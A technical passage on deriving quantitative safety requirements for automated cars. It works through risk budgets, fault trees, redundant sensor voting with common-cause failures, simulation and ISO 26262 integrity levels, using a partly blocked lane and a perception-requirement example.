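In the example, the car is allowed one such mistake in five million hours. The engineers judge this rate unrealistic for the planned sensors and advise dropping automatic lane changes. They then have to repeat the analysis for the changed product.

The remaining option is a safety requirement. In the partly blocked lane, fleet data give one encounter every 50 operating hours, or 0.02 per hour. A collision is certain if the car drives on, because the scenario includes only cases in which the stopped vehicle is in its path. From statistics on crashes in which only a small part of the car's front makes contact, the engineers estimate a 0.1 probability of death. Without any reaction by the system, the scenario would cause 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours. They allow it 10⁻⁹ per hour, so:

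$$p_b = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The car may therefore fail in at most one of two million encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, a single car would need to drive for 100 million hours to have two million encounters. All these figures are illustrative.

The engineers repeat the calculation for the other injury levels and use the strictest limit. Suppose that 30% of these collisions cause severe or fatal injuries and that the budget for such injuries is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The resulting limit would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the stricter limit for deaths would still apply.

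The resulting requirement is that the system shall avoid a collision with a partially blocking vehicle. Its integrity level is ASIL B, on ISO 26262's scale from A to D. The standard derives this level from separate classes for exposure, controllability and severity, so engineers cannot derive it from the figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Krook and colleagues use a shorter calculation to reach a limit, because their targets apply to impacts instead of injuries. They divide the average time between encounters by the minimum time between impacts. On city roads with a speed of 70 km/h, they assume that a pedestrian appears in the road once in 10,000 hours. Impacts at 10 to 20 km/h are allowed at most once in a million hours, so at most 1% of encounters may end in one. In their example, a car travelling at 60 km/h has such an impact in 5% of encounters, so it may not drive that fast there. On motorways, they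 assume one pedestrian in 10 million hours, so the car would meet the limit for these impacts without any measures, even if every encounter ended in one.

### Sharing the budget among scenarios

The budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for the partly blocked lane is a choice. The only firm constraint is that all the budgets together must not exceed the target for the whole car. With BMW's illustrative human rate of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and a safety factor of 2, a project could start with the following division, in which every budget except that for the partly blocked lane is invented:

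| Scenario | Budget (deaths per hour) |
|---|---|
| Vehicle partly blocking the lane | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Vehicle cutting in | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Inadequate braking behind the vehicle ahead | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Needless emergency braking | 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Risks accepted without measures | 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reserve for hazards not yet found | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

It is easy to forget to add up the risks from all the behaviours that can cause the same harm. Putze and colleagues found that an example in ISO 21448 derives a limit for one dangerous behaviour as if it alone caused the harm. They describe two ways that sheets of ice from a truck's roof could injure people in an automated car. The car might follow too closely because it cannot detect the ice, or it might detect the ice falling and swerve badly. The combined risk from both behaviours must stay within the limit for that harm. Adding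 the risks may count some accidents twice, but this only makes the estimate more cautious.

Engineers can make the same mistake when they split a scenario. If they divide the partly blocked lane into ten narrower scenarios and give each the original budget, they allow ten times as many deaths. ISO 26262 does not prevent this, because the risk it implicitly accepts for each hazard is the same however many hazards there are.

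Budgets are provisional, and engineers adjust them as they learn how well the system performs. In the table above, moving 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ from "vehicle cutting in" to the partly blocked lane would relax the latter's limit from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ and make the limit for cutting in 42% stricter. It makes sense to give more budget to scenarios that are expensive to improve, but a change to the system can affect several scenarios at once. If the car brakes more readily for stopped vehicles, it may also brake more often when there is no obstacle, which can happen at any time during the drive.

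Sometimes a risk is too large to cover by reallocating the risk budget. Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters with a partly blocked lane and estimated a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ probability of severe or fatal injury per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, this comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour, more than seven times the assumed human rate for all situations together. Most of the risk came from the car's own speed. Lowering the system's maximum speed would have made it available too rarely. Making the sensors react faster was not an option either, because the delay came mainly from a filter that prevents needless braking. But vehicles tend to stop between lanes when the neighbouring lane is congested, so the engineers limited how much faster than that lane the car may drive. They chose the limit so that the risk fell within the overall budget.

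### Errors in the exposure estimate

An error in the estimated number of encounters makes the limit wrong by the same factor. If the car meets a partly blocked lane every 25 hours instead of every 50, the limit halves to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A system that just met the old limit would then cause twice the budgeted number of deaths, even if every test of its failure probability was correct.

Part of this error is statistical. Suppose the estimate of one encounter in 50 hours came from 10 encounters in 500 hours of recordings. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.010 to 0.037 encounters per hour, and the corresponding limits would run from 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ down to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. With 1,000 encounters in 50,000 hours, the uncertainty would shrink to about ±6%. Recording more encounters is usually much cheaper than making the system twice as reliable.

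Engineers also have to define the scenario by specifying how far the stopped vehicle protrudes into the lane and how fast the car may be going, and they have to count encounters by the same definition. If they count only vehicles that protrude by more than a metre, but the car can also hit those that protrude by less, they will underestimate the exposure.

More data will not help if the automated car meets different situations from the cars in the recordings. Putze and colleagues point out that exposure depends on the system, for example on its choice of route. Warg and colleagues add that an automated car can avoid many dangerous situations through its own earlier decisions. A car that, for comfort, avoids braking harder than 3 m/s² will seldom need to brake much harder. But a system without automatic lane changes could meet partly blocked lanes more often than fleet data suggest, because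 human drivers may change lanes well before they reach a stopped vehicle. Engineers should therefore check the exposure again once the system is driving.

Both formulas also assume that the factors can be estimated separately, which is wrong when the factors share a cause such as speed. Suppose half of the encounters happen at low speed, with a failure probability of 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a 0.02 probability of death in a collision, and half at high speed, where these probabilities are 9 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.18. The averages are 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.1, as in BMW's example, so the scenario appears to meet its budget. But the true rate is 1.64 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, 64% over budget, because the car fails more often at high speed, where a collision is also more likely to be fatal. Werling and colleagues recommend using cautious estimates or dividing the scenario into sub-scenarios in such cases.

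### Hazards missing from the list

These calculations cover only the hazards that somebody has thought of. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can claim to find every hazard, even for a system as narrow as theirs. They combine a model of the intended driving behaviour with a six-layer description of the traffic environment, which ranges from the road to weather and digital information. They check the result against field data during development. This makes them less likely to miss a hazard, but nobody can calculate by how much.

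Warg and colleagues propose defining the incident classes of their risk norm, for example collisions with pedestrians below and above 10 km/h, so that every possible incident falls into exactly one class. The list is then complete by definition, and no injury can fall outside the limits. This solves only part of the problem, because an engineer who has never thought of a vehicle stopped between two lanes will not design or test for one, even though a limit on collisions with other vehicles applies to it. Warg and colleagues accept that engineers will still need to analyse scenarios when they design the system.

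The table above reserves 20% of the target for hazards discovered later. This makes every other limit 20% lower than if engineers had divided the whole target in the same proportions, but they do not have to renegotiate all the limits each time they discover a hazard. Setting a reserve is not evidence that the risk from undiscovered hazards will fit within it.

Field data can test whether the reserve is large enough, but only slowly. If engineers record $T$ hours of driving without meeting an unlisted hazard, they can conclude with 95% confidence that such hazards occur less than about $3/T$ times per hour. Suppose the system does not react to these hazards and one in ten is fatal. To show that they fit within a reserve of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, engineers would need 300 million hours of driving without meeting one. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 200 hours a year would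 take 15 years to drive that long.

General protective functions reduce the number of hours needed. If emergency braking works for 999 of 1,000 unlisted obstacles, 300,000 hours are enough, and the same fleet covers them in less than a week. But the figure of 999 in 1,000 also needs evidence, which is hard to collect for obstacles that nobody has described. Someone also has to recognise unlisted hazards in the recordings even when they caused no harm.

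Field data are more useful for finding missing hazards than for proving that none remain. If each month of recordings still adds scenarios, the list is incomplete. When engineers find a new hazard, they estimate its exposure, give it a budget from the reserve and derive a limit, as they do for any other hazard. If the reserve is too small, they have to take budget from other scenarios, improve the system or restrict where it may drive.

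## Dividing the limit among components and redundant channels

The limit for the partly blocked lane, one failure in two million encounters, applies to the whole car. To derive limits for the sensors and brakes, engineers need a model of how failures of these parts combine. They usually begin with a fault tree, a diagram with AND and OR gates that shows which combinations of component failures cause a system failure. The system failure is at the top of the tree, and basic events are at the bottom. Basic events are failures that the engineers do not break down further, such as a misclassified object or a broken thruster.

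### Calculating up and down a fault tree

At an AND gate, the event above the gate happens only if all the failures below it happen. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the failures are independent and have probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the formulas are:

$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n \qquad\qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n) \approx p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

The approximation holds when the probabilities are small. Independence matters much more at AND gates than at OR gates, where the sum is never too low even if the failures are related. The product for an AND gate can be far too low, because if two failures always happen together, the probability of both equals the probability of either one.

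Suppose that the underwater robot can come too close to a pipeline in two ways. Either the classifier fails to recognise the pipeline and the acoustic sensor also fails to warn of it, or the thrusters push the robot off course. The tree has an AND gate for the first way and an OR gate at the top. Let the classifier fail in 0.5% of approaches, the acoustic sensor in 1% and the thrusters in 0.002% (all invented figures). The calculation upwards gives:

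$$0.005 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 10^{-5} = 7 \times 10^{-5}$$

Engineers can also work down from a target. If the robot may come too close in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches (10⁻⁴), and thruster failures account for 2 × 10⁻⁵, then 8 × 10⁻⁵ remains for the other branch. With the same acoustic sensor, the classifier can fail in up to 0.8% of approaches. That limit would fall to 0.16% with a cheaper sensor that fails in 5% of approaches, and rise to 8% with one that fails in 0.1%.

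All three allocations meet the target because the tree gives one equation with several unknowns. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to try different values, see which ones affect the top event most, and choose the allocation most practical to build. This may take several rounds because the classifier may need retraining to meet its share of the limit.

Their own tree for the simulated robot has loss of a safe distance to assets as its top event. One path to that event starts with a misclassified asset, and the published diagram omits several other branches. They do not assign a tolerable probability to the top event in either the case study or the appendices. Their safety argument gives the classifier's maximum allowed pmi only as a symbol, $P_{req}$. They estimate the classifier's actual pmi, but without a value for $P_{req}$ there is no way to tell whether it is low enough. A real safety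 case for the robot would have to set a tolerable probability for the top event.

### Two-out-of-three voting

BMW's example has an illustrative target. The car cannot avoid a stopped vehicle that its perception system misses, so perception may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. The brakes and other components also need a share of this limit, but for simplicity the calculations below allocate all of it to perception.

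Werling and colleagues conclude that such a demanding limit requires redundancy. Their design has three parallel channels that perform the same safety function, one each for camera, radar and lidar. Each channel tracks the objects ahead and calculates the distance the car needs to stop. If an object in the lane is closer than that, the channel requests emergency braking, and the car brakes if at least two channels request it. A separate comfort function handles normal driving. The emergency function acts only if the comfort function does not respond sufficiently, so safety does not depend on the comfort function.

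Requiring two votes is a compromise between missed vehicles and needless braking. Suppose that each channel independently misses 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles and mistakes 1 in 1,000 bridges for an obstacle:

| The car brakes if | It misses a stopped vehicle | It brakes needlessly at a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel requests it | 1 in 1 billion | About 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two channels request it | About 3 in 1 million | About 3 in 1 million |
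| All three channels request it | About 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

For channels with different miss probabilities, the probability that at least two miss the same vehicle is:

$$P = p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1(1-p_2)p_3 + (1-p_1)p_2p_3 + p_1p_2p_3$$

Each of the first three terms is the probability that one particular pair misses the vehicle while the third channel detects it. The last term is the probability that all three miss it.

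In the paper's example, engineers re-enact the partly blocked lane 1,000 times on a test track, and the three channels miss the stopped vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. This Bayesian estimate stays above zero even for a channel that has not missed yet. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels are independent, the voting formula gives a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the limit for the partly blocked lane. Werling and colleagues obtain the same result from the same counts in an example with pedestrians.

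The paper misprints the three estimates for the blocked lane as 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴, which are too low by a factor of ten. Those values would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so the system would appear to meet its limit.

For three equally good channels, the formula is close to $3p^2$. To meet the limit, each channel may miss at most:

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{5 \times 10^{-7}}{3}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

This is one miss in about 2,450 encounters, a limit roughly 800 times looser than the system's. The channels can have different limits. If radar and lidar each miss 1 in 10,000 stopped vehicles, the camera can be allowed to miss about 1 in 400, which helps if the camera is hard to improve.

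Redundancy relaxes the limits only for the parts that are redundant. If the voter fails to pass on the braking requests, the car does not brake, however well the sensors work. The voter's failure probability must therefore stay well below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Werling and colleagues assume that the voter works as specified because it is simple.

### When channels miss the same vehicle

A common-cause failure is a failure of several channels at once for a shared reason. The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share $\beta$ of each channel's misses affects all the channels together and that the rest are independent. For two-out-of-three voting with equal channels, this gives:

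$$P \approx 3\,[(1-\beta)\,p]^2 + \beta p$$

Suppose that each channel misses 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles and that 1% of these misses are shared. The shared term alone is then about 4 × 10⁻⁶, eight times the limit for the whole system. To meet the limit despite the shared misses, the channels have to be much better:

| Share of misses in common | Highest miss probability per channel | One miss in about |
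|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,450 encounters |
| 0.1% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,600 encounters |
| 1% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 encounters |
| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 encounters |

Once the channels share 1% of their misses, those shared misses account for almost all the remaining risk. Adding a fourth channel with the same weakness would hardly reduce that risk, while halving the proportion of shared misses would nearly halve it.

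Werling and colleagues point out that failures are too rare for engineers to estimate such parameters easily. To conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of a channel's misses are shared, engineers would have to examine about 3,000 of its misses and find that none were shared. A channel that misses 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles would need more than 7 million encounters to produce that many. Testing the complete system against its limit at the same confidence would take about 6 million encounters, so showing independence directly takes at least as much testing as the redundancy was meant to save. Engineers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as knowledge of how the sensors work and tests in conditions where misses are more common.

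### Evidence on how often perception errors coincide

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that some pairs of sensors have "completely non-correlated errors", and offer this independence as a way to avoid testing a car for more than a billion hours. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to affect cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but the camera may miss a vehicle while the lidar may report one that does not exist. This difference helps a vote, because two channels that err in opposite directions do not both miss the same vehicle.

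Their argument covers only the causes of error that they list. Werling and colleagues describe another cause, which is that the algorithms for both radar and lidar sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Both could therefore miss the stopped vehicle in the partly blocked lane. Two missing votes are enough to prevent braking, so the car would then not brake even if the camera detected the vehicle.

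Some shared failures come from software and calibration faults rather than from the traffic situation. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it, and calibration faults that shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. The paper concludes that redundancy also needs dedicated fault detection. BMW's three channels all use the car's own speed and need the lane's position. If they share one lane estimate, an error in it could make them all place the stopped vehicle outside the lane. Werling and colleagues leave errors in speed and lane estimation out of their simplified example, but a real case would have to include them.

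Separately trained neural networks also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks to classify handwritten characters and small photographs, varying the training data, the architecture and the initial weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. When errors are rare and equally frequent in both networks, this means that if one network gets an input wrong, the other does too about 60% of the time. If two of BMW's channels each missed 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles with this correlation, they would both miss the same vehicle in about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, nearly 500 times the limit.

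They also trained groups of up to five networks with an added incentive to make different errors. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. They then imitated separate sensors by showing each network a different two-dimensional projection of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough for the full benefit of independent channels.

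These were simple tasks, and the digit projections are much more alike than a camera image and a radar echo, so the correlation between BMW's channels is probably well below 0.60. However, even 0.01 would be too high. BMW sensibly trains its three channels on independent datasets, but the experiments suggest that separate data do not make networks independent. The stronger argument for BMW's design is that the sensors use different physical principles.

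Measurements on real sensors are harder to find. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) identifies causes that last a few seconds and produce errors in many consecutive measurements, such as low sun, a gust of heavy rain or an object that reflects poorly. Some of these can impair several sensors at once. In the paper's synthetic case study of majority voting, engineers could demonstrate reliability by test driving if errors in different sensors were only weakly dependent. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) estimates sensor reliability from Waymo's driving data without a separate record of which objects were there. The estimates could get close to the correct values but were not robust to the choice of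 parameters. These studies do not provide a reliable value of $\beta$, so a builder will have to investigate the channels of the actual car.

### Modelling shared causes

If engineers know of a shared cause of misses, they can measure each channel's miss rate with and without it. Suppose that 1 in 100 stopped vehicles is a low trailer and that half of each channel's misses involve one. A channel that misses 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of all stopped vehicles then misses about 2% of low trailers. Even if the channels miss low trailers independently of each other, two or more channels miss the same trailer about 0.12% of the time. These joint misses occur in 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ of all encounters with stopped vehicles, which is 25 times the limit. The simple voting formula would put the same system exactly at the limit.

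BMW's dependent performance analysis extends this idea to many causes at once. Engineers first run test-track experiments to find conditions that affect each channel. Werling and colleagues compare two experimental designs, using data generated from a known formula with four possible influences, which are the stopped vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the car's speed, and rain. Changing one influence at a time, with 100 test runs, revealed only the effects of offset and speed. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values, with 96 runs, also revealed that the angle matters and that its effect depends on speed. The second design's results matched the formula. They advise keeping even a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels, because it can make them fail together.

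The engineers then arrange the influences in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it, called its parents. The joint distribution of all the variables is the product of these smaller distributions:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

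Engineers can therefore estimate each part from a different source. In the blocked-lane example, customer cars supply data on speeds, positions and vehicle types, test-track runs show how far away each channel detects the vehicle, and accident research links collision speed to injury. The network also includes shared causes outside the sensors. For example, rain shortens detection distance and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. A model that treated the two as independent would underestimate the number of collisions.

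### Simulating the encounter

A fault tree treats detection as a success or a failure, but a late detection can still reduce the speed of a collision or prevent it. Werling and colleagues therefore use fault trees early in development and move to simulation as data become available. They simulate each encounter as follows:

1. Draw a type of stopped vehicle, its mass and position, and the car's speed.
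2. Draw the distance at which each channel detects the vehicle, given these conditions.
3. Find the distance at which each channel requests braking. This is the detection distance or the distance needed to stop, whichever is shorter.
4. Take the middle of the three distances, which is where the second channel requests braking.
5. Subtract the distance the car travels before it starts to brake, and calculate the collision speed, if any.
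6. Calculate the probability of injury at that speed.

If the car is travelling at speed $v_0$ and braking begins at distance $d$ with deceleration $a$, the collision speed is:

$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}$$

The car stops in time if the expression under the root is zero or negative. Suppose it is travelling at 54 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs about 23.6 metres to stop. If the channels detect the stopped vehicle at 40, 20 and 12 metres, they request braking at 23.6, 20 and 12 metres, and the vote succeeds at 20 metres. The car covers 7.5 metres before it brakes and hits the vehicle at about 25 km/h. A fault tree that counted the two late detections as complete misses would assume a collision at 54 km/h.

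Repeating these steps 100,000 times gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, which led BMW's engineers to limit the car's speed relative to the neighbouring lane. Two independent channels would both miss a vehicle completely with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Such misses could account for at most a fifth of the injury probability, even if every resulting collision caused a severe or fatal injury. By these illustrative figures, most of the risk came from vehicles that the car detected too late. A fault tree that included only complete misses would have left out this risk.

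The 95% confidence interval around the result is ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about a fifth of the estimate. It covers only the randomness of the simulation. To estimate a risk one hundredth as high with the same relative precision, the engineers would need about 10 million simulated encounters. Werling and colleagues say millions of samples are no problem with a simple model of the car. Running the car's actual software in the simulation is much slower, so they recommend sampling methods that concentrate on rare, dangerous cases.

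The confidence interval does not cover errors in the model. In one of the paper's examples, vehicle position, angle and speed explain about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of a sensor's detection distance, and the simulation treats the rest as independent noise. If an unrecorded cause, such as the colour or surface of the stopped vehicle, produces some of that noise, it may affect several channels together, which would make the simulated risk too low. Engineers can check for this by testing whether the unexplained errors of different channels are correlated in the test data. Werling and colleagues found such a correlation between a camera's position and velocity errors and describe how to include it in the model.

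### Finding what contributes most to the risk

Sensitivity analysis measures how the result changes when an input changes, which helps engineers decide which component to improve. For the channels that missed 0, 1 and 2 vehicles in 1,000 encounters, the voting formula gives a combined miss probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the miss probability of the worst channel reduces this to 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, while halving that of the best channel reduces it only to 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. Improving the worst channel is therefore the better choice if it costs no more than improving the best.

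This is a local analysis, which changes one value slightly from its current setting. It works well for parameters that engineers can choose, and BMW used it to set the limit on speed relative to the neighbouring lane. A global analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together over their whole ranges. Engineers can plot the simulated encounters to see which conditions are associated with a high risk of injury, or calculate how much of the variation in risk each input explains. Such plots showed that the car's own speed was the main source of risk in the blocked lane, and suggested that more accurate brake control would make little difference.

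The same analysis shows where better data would help. Engineers often begin with cautious assumptions, such as that every position error is as large as the specification permits. If one such assumption accounts for much of the estimated risk, replacing it with measurements may be cheaper than redesigning the car. Werling and colleagues keep the cautious assumptions that have little effect on the result. They also warn that seemingly cautious assumptions do not always produce cautious results.

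### Integrity levels and redundant channels

The simulation covers sensors and algorithms that perform imperfectly, but not programming mistakes. Developers control those through the working methods prescribed for each integrity level. For example, BMW's voter has level B on ISO 26262's scale, so its developers must analyse the code automatically and run tests that execute every line and every branch. Random hardware faults are easier to quantify, and engineers calculate their effect with fault trees and published failure rates.

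IEC 61508 links its four integrity levels to failure probabilities. For frequent demands, level 4 covers 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and each lower level allows ten times as many. At 0.02 encounters per hour, the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter equals 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, on the border between levels 3 and 4. ISO 26262 derives its levels from broad classes instead of failure probabilities, and here they lead to level B, the second lowest of four. Its levels also generally rise with annual hours of use, although more use does not make the system any less safe compared with a human driver. Werling and colleagues propose that a future standard link its levels to failure probabilities, as IEC 61508 does, and let developers set the acceptable risk separately.

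ISO 26262 allows developers to divide a requirement's integrity level among redundant parts. This step, called decomposition, makes development cheaper because parts can be built to lower levels. de Oliveira, Braga and colleagues (2014), in *A Pattern to Argue the Compliance of System Safety Requirements Decomposition*, explain the rules as arithmetic. Levels A to D count as 1 to 4 points, and quality management counts as 0. The parts' points must add up to those of the original requirement, so two parts at level B can share a level D requirement, and two at level A can share a level B requirement.

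They write that these rules include no assumptions about independence. Werling and colleagues, who cite the 2018 edition, list sufficient independence as a prerequisite, and a builder should follow that reading. The earlier paper also treats components as independent if an AND gate connects them in the fault tree. But the gate means only that both must fail to cause the hazard, and a shared programming library could make both fail at once.

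BMW's channels did not qualify for lower levels because each part must also meet the original safety requirement by itself. The requirement is to avoid a collision with a partly blocking vehicle, and every channel sometimes fails to detect such a vehicle. All three channels therefore had to keep level B, even though the vote can prevent a software fault in one of them from affecting the car. The level matters less in practice for the neural networks, because ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe different methods for different integrity levels.

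This prerequisite matters because, if a software fault disables one channel, the car brakes only if both of the others detect the vehicle. With the test-track estimates above, losing the best channel raises the probability of a miss from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻³.

But the redundancy still has some value against software faults, and the rule gives no credit for it. Suppose that engineers reserve a tenth of the limit, 5 × 10⁻⁸, for faults that disable a single channel, and that each channel otherwise misses 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles. Each channel could then have such a fault in about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, which is 400 times the rate allowed for a component whose failure alone would cause a collision. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could allow this kind of numerical analysis. The people revising it would first have to agree on how likely software faults are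 at each integrity level and how often the same fault appears in several channels.

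## Writing the requirement for a perception component

Each of BMW's three channels may miss at most 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles. A test engineer cannot check this limit until a miss is defined. If the camera first reports the stopped vehicle at 10 metres, it has detected the vehicle, but too late for the car to stop. It might also report the vehicle early but place it in the neighbouring lane, or report it briefly and then lose it.

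### What counts as a miss

The minimum distance at which the camera must detect a stopped vehicle depends on the car's speed. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 9.1 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 28.2 metres from 60 km/h. Position errors can reduce the distance available for braking. If the camera places the stopped vehicle one metre too far away and the car has no margin for this error, it hits the vehicle at about 13 km/h.

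Speed errors can be worse. Suppose the car's safety check allows for the distance the other vehicle would need to stop. If the radar measures a stationary vehicle's speed as 36 km/h, the car brakes 7 metres too late and hits it at 36 km/h.

A testable requirement for one channel could therefore look like this. The values are invented, except for the failure limit, BMW's operating conditions and the minimum protrusion of 1 metre, which comes from BMW's simulation:

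| Part of the requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | Stationary cars and trucks that protrude at least 1 m into the lane |
| Conditions | Day, night and tunnels, no rain, own speed up to 60 km/h |
| Distance | Reported before the car is closer than its stopping distance plus 2 m |
| Duration | No gap longer than 0.3 s from then until the car has stopped |
| Position error | At most 1 m too far away and 0.3 m too far to the side |
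| Speed error | At most 1 m/s |
| Failure limit | Any of the above violated in at most 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters |

Errors in the opposite direction, such as reporting a vehicle closer than it is, cause unnecessary braking and need a separate requirement with its own budget.

The conditions also need numeric limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets them for the object detector of an automated valet parking system. It classes rain as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour and puts fog in the most severe class when visibility is below 60 metres. The paper also refines such limits by fitting decision trees to simulated drives, but engineers should check the results before using them. For example, if the fog value in one printed rule for fast driving in heavy rain means visibility, as it does elsewhere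 in the paper, the rule allows the system to operate when visibility is below 2.6 km and forbids it when visibility is better.

### From frames to encounters

Developers usually measure a detector's miss rate per image, or frame, while the requirement limits misses per encounter. If a detector misses a stopped vehicle in 35% of frames, one detection is enough, and the car gets eight independent frames in time, the probability of missing the vehicle in all of them is:

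$$0.35^8 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-4}$$

This detector would meet the limit, even though it misses the vehicle in a third of all frames. But the result depends on how many frames are available. At ten frames per second and 54 km/h, the car travels 12 metres in eight frames. In the partly blocked lane, the vehicle ahead may hide the stopped vehicle until there is time for only four frames, and the detector would then miss 1.5% of stopped vehicles. Requiring detections in three of the eight frames before the car brakes, to avoid reacting to false detections, would raise the probability of failure to 2.5%.

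But successive frames are rarely independent, because a trailer that is too dark to detect in one frame is still dark in the next. In each of the following cases, the detector misses 35% of all frames:

| Miss rate per frame | Vehicles missed in all eight frames |
|---|---|
| 35% for every vehicle | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% for half of the vehicles, 50% for the other half | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% for 1% of the vehicles, 34.3% for the rest | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

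Ordinary variation between vehicles is enough to raise the probability of missing every frame to almost five times the limit. If 1% of vehicles are invisible to the detector in every frame, the probability is 25 times the limit, and extra frames hardly help because it can never fall below 1%. For a given average miss rate per frame, variation between vehicles always raises the probability of missing every frame. A test that reports only the average cannot distinguish these three detectors.

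Engineers have to count complete approaches to different vehicles rather than frames, because a thousand frames from 20 approaches contain only 20 vehicles. If 1% of vehicles are invisible to the component, a test needs about 300 such approaches to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those vehicles.

### Hazardous misperception patterns

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that existing safety cases made claims about crash rates and detector accuracy without showing how one followed from the other. For example, a template by other researchers contained sample claims about crashes per million miles and about the share of images in which a detector recognises traffic lights, with no argument connecting them. Salay and colleagues' Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for this missing argument.

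The template centers on hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left may fail to detect an oncoming vehicle for several frames and turn into its path. Missing a parked car far behind it in the same frames would be harmless, so the pattern excludes such errors.

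For each pattern, the linking argument breaks down the probability of a crash into three factors:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{errors, scenario})$$

The argument needs evidence for a limit on each factor and evidence that the pattern includes every sequence of errors that could cause a crash in that scenario. As with the risk budgets for scenarios, the limits for all patterns and a reserve for unlisted hazards add up to the limit for the whole component.

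Only the middle factor depends on the detector. Engineers split it into cases by conditions that affect perception without changing what the car has to do, such as lighting or crowded scenes. For each condition, a formula links the probability of the whole sequence to the miss rate per frame. Salay and colleagues call this miss rate a risk-aware performance metric because it counts only errors that belong to a hazardous pattern. When engineers retrain the detector, they have to measure these rates again, but the rest of the argument usually stays the same.

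Salay and colleagues demonstrate the template with a lidar detector called PointPillars and a stopped car ahead. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The car drives at up to 40 km/h and normally brakes gently for the stopped car. Analysis and simulation show that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames per second.
2. The tracking software remembers a car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A dangerous interruption therefore takes at least 14 missed frames.
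3. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least 14 misses is:

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}\,p^l(1-p)^{55-l}$$

4. On KITTI, a public dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. With a 99% confidence margin, these rates become 6.7% and 11.0%.
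5. The formula gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the limit is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach.

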